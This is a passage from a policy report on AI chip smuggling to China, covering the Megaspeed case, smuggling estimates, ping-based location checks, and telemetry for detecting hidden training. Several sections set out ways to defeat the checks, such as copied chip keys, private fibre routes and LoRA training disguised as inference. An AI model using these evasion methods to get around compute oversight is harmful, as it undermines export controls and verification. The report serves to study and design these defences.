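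The purchasing records show that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Suppliers without recognised credentials bundled the chips into contracts worth millions, much as crews mix illegal fish with legal fish in one hold. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. The contracts prove that demand exists, but 56 chips in six months are weak evidence of the total volume. A registry could not make a Chinese university supply a chip's identifier, but an investigator who obtained one could look up the chip's last lawful holder, which would be more useful to enforcement than knowing about the purchase.

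Trade statistics cover far more goods than court cases do, but in much less detail. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page summarises a comparison by Isabel Juniewicz, who found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Researchers used the same kind of comparison to find unreported bluefin tuna. Epoch AI calls the gap of more than $3 billion consistent with smuggling, but customs totals in dollars can't support a stronger conclusion. The two countries may value the goods differently, or Malaysia may have recorded some as exports to Singapore or Hong Kong because they stopped there on the way. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. A registry with an identifier for each chip could settle such questions.

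In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington had asked the country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips, so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025). This amounts to a request for a national registry of imports. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) puts more emphasis on resellers and distributors, recommending stronger and more consistent checks on them.

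### Megaspeed

The most disputed case concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company with unclear ownership. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and Kondi cites press reports that it was the largest importer of that hardware in Southeast Asia. Kondi also found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Such ties would justify closer checks, but they would not show that any chips went to China.

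Epoch AI quotes a report that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That left 50,000, or 37 per cent, unaccounted for. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting on what happened next. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia said everything was where it should be. In December it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but gave no number. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they held no Megaspeed equipment.

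Bloomberg also found that the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. These may or may not be the same 50,000 chips. If they are, Nvidia could have found every chip on its own list and still missed more than a third of what Megaspeed had imported. A manufacturer's records evidently can't serve as a registry if they omit its partners' sales.

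Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, except for parts and replacement components that the Commerce Department allowed. But Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips that November, worth about $787 million. That is too many to be routine spares, though a partner might have been filling an older order.

Megaspeed has consistently denied wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement, reported in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. But in November 2026 the ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, and was checking with customs whether they had re-exported any chips (AsiaOne's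 *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026)). The day before, Megaspeed had said it took its export-control obligations "extremely seriously" and had hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips.

Officials have been slow to reach a conclusion about Megaspeed, and the events below do not prove that it diverted chips. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and sent agents to the company in June 2025, after which the Justice Department took over the criminal side, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Singapore's police spent a year investigating suspected false declarations in server purchases. They found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's then chief executive had committed an offence, but concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in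 the company. By early December 2026 the United States had put Speedmatrix on a trade blacklist, and the landlord DayOne then cut ties with it, as Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports.

In fisheries terms, the case combines hidden ownership, as with refrigerated carriers, and a mass-balance discrepancy. A registry would have helped much more with the second problem. If every partner had reported its sales, officials would have had a list of all 136,000 chips. If 37 per cent of those were missing, an inspector who asked to see ten chips chosen at random would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If Nvidia was right about the warehouses, the same check could have cleared Megaspeed within weeks.

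### How researchers estimate the total

Tavenner's figure of more than 450,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025 is close to two estimates that use different units. Epoch AI's median is 466,000 chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk's is 452,000 H100-equivalents, or about 378,000 physical chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed by an H100's. The table gives medians, with 90 per cent confidence intervals in brackets, as Epoch AI reports them.

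| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2024 and 2025 | H100-equivalents, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | No estimate | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk, using CNAS for 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, announced the estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist. They drew partly on Chinese online marketplaces, where CNAS (2025) counted 132 listings for restricted chips. Among listings that mentioned the seller's stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for separate cards about 400, which implied around 100,000 H100s on sale in December 2024. Grunewald and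 Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips.

Epoch AI adapted this approach to calculate how many chips smugglers sell inside China:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × yearly sales per seller ÷ share of smuggled chips that go through such sellers.

For 2024, the estimate assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that such dealers handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips. Repeated random draws from these ranges produced a spread of totals, with a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents over the two years.

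Epoch AI also worked from the supply side, using indictments and press investigations:

smuggled chips = chips in known cases × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that is detected.

The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nine-tenths of that total, and no court has established the quantity in either. Epoch AI allowed for this uncertainty by assuming that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did.

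The share detected matters even more, and nobody has measured it for chips. Epoch AI used a median of 25 per cent, influenced by research that found detection rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It argues that investigators who catch a repeat smuggler also learn about earlier shipments, so the rate should be higher than for drugs. Its range starts at 10 per cent and ends at 80 per cent in the main text, but at 60 per cent in a note. Suppose that 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases did reach China. The total would then depend on the assumed rate as follows:

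- 520,000 if investigators detect 25 per cent of smuggling
- 1.3 million if they detect 10 per cent
- about 160,000 if they detect 80 per cent

The supply-side median was 530,000. Averaging the random draws from both methods, with more weight on the supply side, gave the combined figure of about 660,000. The combined range is narrower than the range from either method alone, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. They are not entirely independent, because both calculations use some of the same press reports. The agreement between the three published estimates is also weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about sellers from CNAS.

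Large-scale smuggling is nevertheless well supported by photographs, contracts, interviews and indictments. But the estimates cannot establish whether it supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power or more than half. Like estimates of illegal fishing, they depend on an assumed share. A chip registry could replace part of that assumption with a measurement. Inspectors who checked a random sample of registered chips would learn what fraction was missing, including chips diverted by people nobody suspected.

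### Trackers hidden in shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected server shipments under investigation, to build cases against smugglers (Fortune, 2025). US investigators have used such trackers for decades on other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts. Two of Reuters' sources described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the box and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves (The American Bazaar). Reuters could not determine how often officials use the trackers (BusinessDay).

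A hidden tracker works without the owner's cooperation, like the tracker on fishing gear that revealed one vessel's meeting with a carrier while the vessel's main AIS was off. But it follows a box rather than a chip, and the repacking alleged in the Super Micro case would have left behind any tracker in the original packaging. Smugglers also now know about hidden trackers and can search the servers for them.

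Officials put trackers in shipments they already suspect, so the results cannot show how common diversion is. If they instead hid trackers in 300 randomly chosen shipments and 15 went to China, they could estimate that roughly 3 to 8 per cent of all shipments were going there. They would need a separate sample of very large orders, because a single buyer such as Company-1 can account for tens of thousands of chips. The estimate would be too low if smugglers found and removed some of the trackers.

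### Chips that stay at their registered address

Some Chinese use of American chips involves no diversion. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports, according to Fortune (2025). If the account is accurate, every chip stayed where its owner had declared it. A record of internet traffic might not have shown the work either, because the engineers carried the data on hard drives.

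Epoch AI's estimates leave out chips that Chinese customers rent outside China. Such rentals were generally legal under the rules in force when it published the estimates in April 2026, subject to limits on certain users and purposes. The closest parallel in fisheries is a foreign company that fishes through a local front in Ghana. The vessel's papers and position can be in order while the benefit goes abroad. Ghana's law forbids this arrangement, whereas renting a chip is often legal. A registry of chip locations would not reveal rentals, whether lawful or unlawful.

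## Tests and cost models of chip location checks

The brokers in the Super Micro case allegedly needed only a hair dryer to put a real server's serial number on a dummy. Ping-based location verification would be harder to fool because the chip itself has to respond to a signal, and its response time limits how far away it can be. Engineers have tested parts of the method, and CSET has compared its cost with that of inspections, but none of this work involved a real smuggler trying to cheat.

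### How a signal limits a chip's distance

A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends back the result. The server uses the matching public key to confirm that the answer came from that chip. Because the number is new each time, nobody can replay an old answer. The server also measures how long the answer takes to arrive.

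No signal travels faster than light, so the timing gives a maximum distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond through air and about 200 km through optical fibre. If the answer arrives after one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 km from the server, or at most 100 km if the signal went through ordinary fibre.

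Suppose a register lists a chip as being in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km from a server in Singapore, and the server gets the chip's reply 8 milliseconds after sending a request. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the chip must be within 1,200 km of Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, and one from Shanghai at least 25. Officials can therefore rule out both places, but the chip could be in Indonesia instead of Malaysia.

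Busy networks, indirect cable routes and the signing all add time, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest answer. An owner could delay the answers on purpose, but this would only make the chip look farther away. Grunewald told Transformer that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than it should be.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an owner could use private fibre and fast connections to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This works against a registry that estimates distance from typical internet delays. If answers from chips in Kuala Lumpur usually take 8 milliseconds, a registry might assume that any 8-millisecond answer comes from about 310 km away, but a chip with a direct fibre line could answer just as quickly from 800 km away. The registry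 can avoid this mistake by calculating with the speed of light, which no connection can exceed, and accepting a larger area.

Using more servers reduces the area where the chip could be. Suppose two servers are 300 km apart and the timing shows that the chip is within 200 km of each. The chip must then be where the 200 km circles around the servers overlap, an area 100 km wide and about 265 km long. A third server off to one side could shorten that area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this approach and also discusses timing signals over satellite networks, although owners would probably have to install antennas for that.

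The device can instead contact the landmark and calculate its own location, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests in its proposal to add tamper-resistant processors to AI hardware. It could then prove that it is in a permitted area without revealing where in that area it is. A chip could also delay its reply to a landmark as long as it can while still confirming that it is in the right region. Either option might reassure a government that does not want a foreign registry to map its data centres.

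### Stolen keys and other weak points

The most important assumption is that the secret key stays in the chip. A smuggler could move a chip from Malaysia to Shanghai and leave a cheap computer behind to answer for it. Without the key, the computer has to forward each challenge to Shanghai and wait for the signed answer, and the check detects the delay. If the smuggler has copied the key, the computer can sign the answer in Malaysia and pass the check.

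Copying a chip's key would take skill. According to *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), Nvidia did not design its current key protection to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. Attackers might extract keys with a laser scanning microscope or a focused ion beam, which can cut into a chip's circuits. The paper does not report extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips might have to repeat the work 10,000 times. A software flaw that leaked keys remotely would be much more dangerous.

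The landmark servers have to be trustworthy too. Avellar and Grunewald point out that someone who took over a server could falsify its measurements. If one company ran all the servers and kept the only copy of the results, other governments would have to trust that company. An international register could let several countries run servers and compare their measurements.

Finally, a chip can answer only once it is installed, switched on and connected to a network. The method would therefore miss diversion between the factory and the data centre, as allegedly happened with the servers that Company-1 repacked and sent to China. Smugglers could also keep a chip off the internet. In either case, officials would know only that the chip had never answered or had stopped answering, not where it was.

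### Why a chip's position is harder to fake than a ship's

AIS and VMS units report a satellite position that the crew, or a transmitter on shore, may be able to falsify. A landmark server instead measures a delay, which the chip's owner can lengthen but cannot shorten below the time light needs to cover the distance. The closest equivalent at sea is the WCPFC's old check of GPS positions against those the Argos system calculated itself.

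When the crew is honest, vessel trackers are much more precise than timing-based chip location checks, because GPS can locate a ship to within metres. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes timing as much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export controls. That is reasonable for checking whether a chip has left Malaysia for China, but an inspector looking for one building among several would also need an address.

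### What engineers have measured

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports one of the few published location tests on an AI chip in a cloud data centre. The researchers measured round-trip times between the machine containing the chip and computers at known locations, then drew a circle around each computer to mark the farthest away the machine could be. The circles ruled out nine of 11 other data-centre locations around the world and were consistent with the true one.

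Two false locations passed, which is unsurprising because a maximum distance cannot rule out every place within it. It would matter a great deal to a registry whether those places were in a different country from the real one. The researchers tested false claims about a machine that stayed in place and answered normally. They did not move the chip or try to fake the timing.

Of the 169 reference computers that responded in the test, one had been listed in the wrong location by its operator. It recorded a round trip of less than a millisecond, which is physically impossible over the supposed distance. The researchers dealt with this by choosing the area that agreed with the most measurements. The same method would tolerate one hacked landmark server, but not an attacker who controlled most of them.

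Other engineers have tested location checks on ordinary cloud servers. *GeoFINDR* (2025) presents software that lets customers check whether a cloud company keeps their data where it promised. The software sends small messages to computers near the declared location and compares the delays with those that other machines in the area record. It also measures the delay inside the cloud company's own network, where a long delay could mean that the public address belongs to a relay for a machine somewhere else. These messages carry no signature from a chip, so they can locate a machine but not prove which chip is inside it.

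Engineers have also demonstrated the signed version on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary and give no distances or error rates. The demonstration shows that existing chips can take part in such a check, but it is weak evidence of how accurate a worldwide system would be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates ping-based tracking highly feasible within two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald think that about one year would be enough.

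### Recognising a chip without its key

Tee and Happel propose to identify chips without the key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model, which can serve as a fingerprint. Their program repeatedly makes different parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. The order depends on the chip and on a starting number that the server supplies, so an old result is useless for a new challenge.

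The researchers ran the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, ten times on each chip with each of two starting numbers, or 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs to register a chip and the other two to test whether they could recognise it. A single test run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. Using the better match of two runs identified every chip, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 98.5 to 100 per cent.

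The experiment tested identity and did not measure locations. Combining identity and location checks would be difficult because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, hundreds of times longer than a signal takes to travel between Singapore and Kuala Lumpur. Tee and Happel warn that an owner could speed up the calculation, for instance by overclocking the chip, and use the time saved to hide a longer signal journey. A 1 per cent gain would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km through fibre and back, which is farther than from Singapore to Hong Kong.

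Registration would also be slow. Using a new starting number every day for five years would require 1,825 numbers, and with eight runs for each, as in the experiment, the manufacturer would have to test every chip for nearly 12 hours before selling it. Nobody yet knows whether the fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages or heats up, or whether they remain distinct among millions of chips. For now, fingerprints look more useful as an occasional check for stolen keys than as a replacement for keys.

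### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence establishes

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the largest system of this kind in use, but Nvidia built it mainly to help customers run their data centres. A customer installs a small program on each server, which reports temperature, power use, faults and other data to Nvidia. The program also collects measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration, which the chip signs with its built-in credentials. An Nvidia service compares these measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or when the customer requests it.

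A pass is good evidence that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case could not have passed. But the signed check works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The software can monitor older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, though it does not verify them this way. The check therefore does not cover many of the chips that smugglers have already taken to China.

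The evidence on location is weaker. Nvidia's *Inventory*, a guide for users, says that the operator supplies a "compute zone" for each server when enrolling it. The earlier *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes compute zones as groups of machines in similar locations, such as a data centre, a state or a country. If an operator entered "Malaysia" for a server in Shanghai, the inventory would list the wrong country, just as a vessel's record would be wrong if its captain reported a false position by hand.

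Press reports suggest that Nvidia can also check the distance. TechInformed, citing a Reuters report from before the software's release, described a feature that estimates a chip's country from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations Under* (2026) also mentions communication delays. Neither Nvidia's technical introduction to the software nor its inventory guide describes such a check. Unless Nvidia publishes how the check works and how accurate it is, auditors should treat the location in a Fleet Intelligence report as the operator's own statement.

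According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia has not said when the new requirement for foreign cloud companies will start or what will happen to companies that refuse. Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, which gives it a second source of evidence. The program that runs on customers' servers cannot change a chip's settings. It is also open source, so a suspicious government could examine it for hidden controls, though that government would still depend on Nvidia for the pass or fail result.

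### CSET's comparison of methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from October 2026, compares the alternatives more broadly. Feldgoise told Tavenner that he and his colleagues sorted the methods into five categories and judged them on four criteria for effectiveness: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

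The table combines CSET's verdicts with one way to cheat each method. The last three rows belong to a single category, geolocation.

| Method | How it works | One way to cheat | Met all four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the chips | Dummy servers with genuine labels | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chosen chips to an inspector | Replicas or swapped serial numbers | No |
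| Video inspection | An inspector watches a video of the site | AI-generated video | No |
| Inventory management tool | Software lists the owner's chips | A false location in the list | No |
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | A receiver calculates the position | Imitation satellite signals | No |
| Network topology | Analysts infer the location from the chip's network connections | Traffic sent through another network | No |
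| Ping-based check | A server times the chip's signed answer | A copied key | Yes |

People can evidently still cheat when the criteria are met. Avellar and Grunewald note that a defendant in the Super Micro case posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. They advise inspectors to check the credentials of the staff who meet them, look for damaged labels and make sure the machines work.

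Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic than CSET about mail-in inspections. They suggest that officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or trade office. The owner would save the cost of hosting inspectors, and officials could lend it spare chips in the meantime. They rate the effectiveness of mail-in inspections as high, the same as site visits and ping-based checks.

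CSET's doubts about security seem justified. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a well-organised smuggler could retrieve a chip before the deadline. A request for 300 chips, the sample needed for a good chance of noticing that 1 per cent are missing, would also seriously disrupt the American supercomputing centre that Avellar and Grunewald use as an example. They argue that requests would be little trouble because data centres already replace faulty chips, but this centre replaced only about 0.45 per cent of its 1,056 chips a year, or roughly five.

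Some engineers prefer to check whether machines are still together. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, one describes neighbouring systems that constantly check for each other's presence. A thief who took a few systems would break the pattern, and could avoid this only by moving the whole "neighborhood". This method could reveal an operator who sold off part of a data centre. It would not have detected diversion by Company-1, which allegedly shipped whole consignments before anyone had installed them.

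### Ten million simulated scenarios

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed. For each scenario, it estimated each method's cost and how many diverted chips the method should detect. Ping-based checks were expected to detect at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

Adding another chip to a location-checking system costs little. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. An earlier IAPS estimate put the cost of setting up a software-only system and maintaining it for several years at less than $1 million. At $12.5 million a year, a network that monitored a million chips would cost $12.50 per chip annually, while Chinese buyers have paid around $30,000 for one chip. In-person inspections, by contrast,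 require a trip to the site for every check.

A simplified calculation shows how the choice between inspections and location pings depends on the assumptions. If exported chips were spread over 1,000 sites and each inspection cost $50,000, visiting every site would cost $50 million. If inspectors found 90 per cent of the diverted chips, a ping-based system that cost $13.5 million in its first year would find more of them per dollar as long as it detected at least a quarter. If smugglers learned to copy keys and the system's detection rate fell to 10 per cent, inspections would find more per dollar.

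CSET's scenarios never produced that second result, so its assumptions must always have made ping-based checks cheap or effective enough to stay ahead. The ranking is fairly robust because it does not depend on one guess about the price of a visit or the amount of smuggling, provided the true values lie within the ranges CSET tried.

But running more scenarios does not add evidence about smugglers. Nobody has measured how often they would succeed in copying a key or taking over a server, and if the rate assumed in the simulation is too low, the error may be in all 10 million scenarios. The simulation also cannot show how many people would give up smuggling once the checks began. Feldgoise expects the extra cost to deter some of them but says the exact effect is unknowable.

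Chips found per dollar is also a narrow measure. A cheap method can score well on it and still find fewer chips in total, or miss the same kind of smuggling every time. For example, ping-based checks give no information about chips in a warehouse, which an inspector can see. CSET therefore recommends supplementing them with physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* similarly describes an imperfect check as a useful early signal of where officials should investigate.

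In the example above, if chips at 20 of the 1,000 sites failed to answer, officials could inspect those 20 for $1 million instead of all 1,000 for $50 million. They would also have to visit a few of the other sites at random, because a smuggler could use copied keys to answer and so stay off the list of 20.

### The limits of a perfect answer

CSET puts the accuracy of ping-based checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News, which cites Tech Times' account of the report. A signal in optical fibre travels 32 km and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even small network delays can make the location estimate less accurate. An owner could move chips unnoticed between neighbouring data centres, even across a border, since central Singapore is less than 32 km from Johor Bahru in Malaysia. Where the nearest landmark server is hundreds of kilometres away, *Flexible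 Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* is probably right that the checks can identify only the country.

Tech Times also reported that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place, according to Voltgrid News. That matters more for a treaty than for export controls. A smuggling ring would have to recover the cost of copying keys from its sales, but a government that wanted a secret cluster could pay a laboratory to copy them. A check could therefore be adequate against resellers in Southeast Asia but not against a major power.

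The timing also cannot show who is using a chip, so it would not reveal remote rentals or the work that Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia to do.

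## Checking what a vessel catches and what a chip computes

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not whether it is being used to train a model or answer customers' questions. Fisheries officers have a similar problem, because a ship's position doesn't show what it has caught. They can infer fishing from the ship's movements, put an observer on board or install cameras. The proposed equivalents for chips are newer, and engineers have tested only some of them.

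### Inferring fishing from a ship's movements

Each kind of fishing gear makes a ship move in a characteristic way. A trawler drags its net at a steady 2.5 to 5.5 knots, typically for three to five hours. A purse seiner circles a school of fish at about 10 knots and then nearly stops while the crew hauls in the net. Longliners are harder to recognise because they set their lines at close to cruising speed, so software has to look for ships that turn back and forth within a small area.

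*Improving Fishing Pattern Detection from Satellite AIS* (de Souza, Boerder and colleagues, 2016) describes software that uses these patterns to label each AIS position as fishing or not fishing. Its accuracy was 83 per cent for trawlers and longliners and 97 per cent for purse seiners. Accuracy for individual longliners ranged from 46 to 99 per cent, and the two highest scores were for ships that did no fishing. For a typical longliner, the software correctly labelled 93 per cent of the fishing positions but also labelled about 43 per cent of the other positions as fishing.

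The researchers had no suitable observer reports or logbooks, so these figures measure agreement with an expert who had studied the tracks, not with what the crews did. A map of fishing built this way is good enough for deciding where to send a patrol, but it doesn't show which species a crew caught, or how much.

### Observers and cameras

An observer on board can identify and count the fish and see what the crew throws back. But observers have to sleep, and they live for weeks among the people they report on. Cameras avoid both problems, though someone has to watch the video. Ships often carry it back to port on hard drives, and reviewers may not see it until months later, when the fish is already on sale.

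The Nature Conservancy's *Monitoring Fishing Activity on the Edge* (2026) describes a trial of software that reviews the video at sea. The environmental group and the company Tryolabs installed it on a tuna longliner in the eastern tropical Pacific, where cameras recorded 191 hauls over 17 trips. Marking fish in video is expensive, so the team's dataset covers only 29 of those hauls, with about 1,100 catches in more than a million images.

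The software finds the fish in each frame, follows each one from frame to frame and counts it when it crosses an imaginary line along the edge of the deck. A fish that crosses the line counts as kept if it stays on deck and as a discard if it goes back over. The software looks at the end of the day for fish that were released without coming aboard. The team tested it on about 90 hours of video not used for training.

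| What the crew did with the fish | Share of fish the software missed | Share of the software's detections that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kept it | 6% | 2% |
| Brought it aboard, then threw it back | 40% | 57% |
| Released it in the water | 23% | 29% |

The test included few discards, so the last two rows are rough. Still, the software was weakest on discards, which inspectors cannot count later in port. It also confused similar species of billfish, though it found every yellowfin tuna the crew kept.

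The team also compared five days of the captain's logbook with the video. The logbook recorded 116 fish, while expert reviewers counted 144 in the video. Two of the days accounted for 25 of the 28 missing fish. The comparison does not show whether the captain left them out deliberately. It also covers only one volunteer vessel, whose crew knew about the cameras, so it cannot show how accurate logbooks are across a fleet.

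The software counted only 69 fish on those days. The crew turned off the system's power each evening to save energy, so between 21 and 45 per cent of the video went unprocessed. When the team later ran the software on all the video, it counted 111, slightly fewer than the captain had. The report's foreword says the software's counts "rival expert human review", which is fair for kept fish in the main test but not for these five days. The software also found seven catches in the test video that the experts had missed. The Nature Conservancy, which wants people to confirm the software's counts, submitted the report to the WCPFC's compliance committee in September 2026.

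### Six layers of evidence about computation

The most complete plan for checking what AI chips compute is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. It covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that operators had described their declared work accurately and that no large undeclared work took place. The paper proposes six layers of evidence, each of which could eventually be enough for verification on its own.

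| Layer | What inspectors would use | Risk to confidential information | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Logs that chips make of their own activity | High if the logs leak, because they could reveal code and models | Unsolved security problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | High unless a sealed device does the analysis | Strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
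| Physical sensors | Power readings, combined with reruns of declared work | Low for a slow meter, high for reruns | Fits existing chips, but needs research and trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Limited if reports are narrow and private | Closest to ready |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Depends on the questions | Simple, with precedents |
| Intelligence | Information from spies and intercepted messages | High, and outsiders cannot easily check the findings | Already possible |

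Whistleblowers are the nearest equivalent of observers at sea. They might reveal a secret project that no instrument measures, but only if enough people know about it and one is willing to report it. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the chip, network and sensor layers until engineers make substantial progress.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a feasibility review from April 2026, reached a similar conclusion about 20 technical controls. It rated cloud companies' records and physical inspections as ready to deploy. On-chip metering and proofs of training, which a treaty would need most, still required research.

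### What cloud companies already record

A cloud company can use its billing records to estimate the most computation each customer could have done:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time.

40,000 H100s running for 90 days at a third of their peak speed would perform about 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above that threshold. A customer who rented 400 chips for the same period could not have come close to it, so the company renting out the chips could ignore that account and almost all its others.

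To find out what the remaining customers are doing, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, suggest these steps:

- The company lists the groups of chips it rents out that are large enough to train a leading model.
- It runs known jobs on them and records their power use, network traffic and chip activity.
- It uses those records to set thresholds or train software that recognises each type of job.
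- It verifies the identity of customers who rent such groups and asks them what they plan to run.
- It compares each declaration with the software's result and investigates any mismatch.

In 2024 a large training run would have kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, sending heavy traffic to each other and little to the internet. Earlier researchers classified AI jobs with 95 per cent accuracy on a public dataset, but they ran most of the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

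Customers give up little confidentiality because the company already holds most of this information and doesn't need to read their code or data. It would have to read them to check finer details, such as which data went into a model. The records leave out companies that run their own chips, and customers can divide a job among several providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open language model, could have been disguised as 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each.

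### Counters on the chip

Nvidia's chips already report their power use, temperature, memory use and other activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether nine of these readings, taken once a second, could reveal training. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work as training. At that rate, a cloud company with 10,000 non-training jobs would get about 300 false alarms.

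The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the software in response. For each of 20 kinds of disguise, they tested a version of the software developed without examples of it. In the hardest case, detection fell to 43 per cent. That disguise used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and mixed the training with ordinary use of the model.

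The readings do not include the model or its data, so they reveal little confidential information. Inspectors can generally trust them when the suspect is a cloud customer, who normally cannot alter the host's readings, so cloud companies could start using such software soon. But the owner of a data centre could send false readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this.

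On-chip metering would go further by counting the operations a chip performs. Existing chips have such counters, but manufacturers designed them for debugging, and people who control the chip's firmware can access them. One proposal puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case beside the chip. Another spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance of computation that runs down with use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that neither has a working prototype. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and four more years to get them into enough chips.

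### Measuring power from outside

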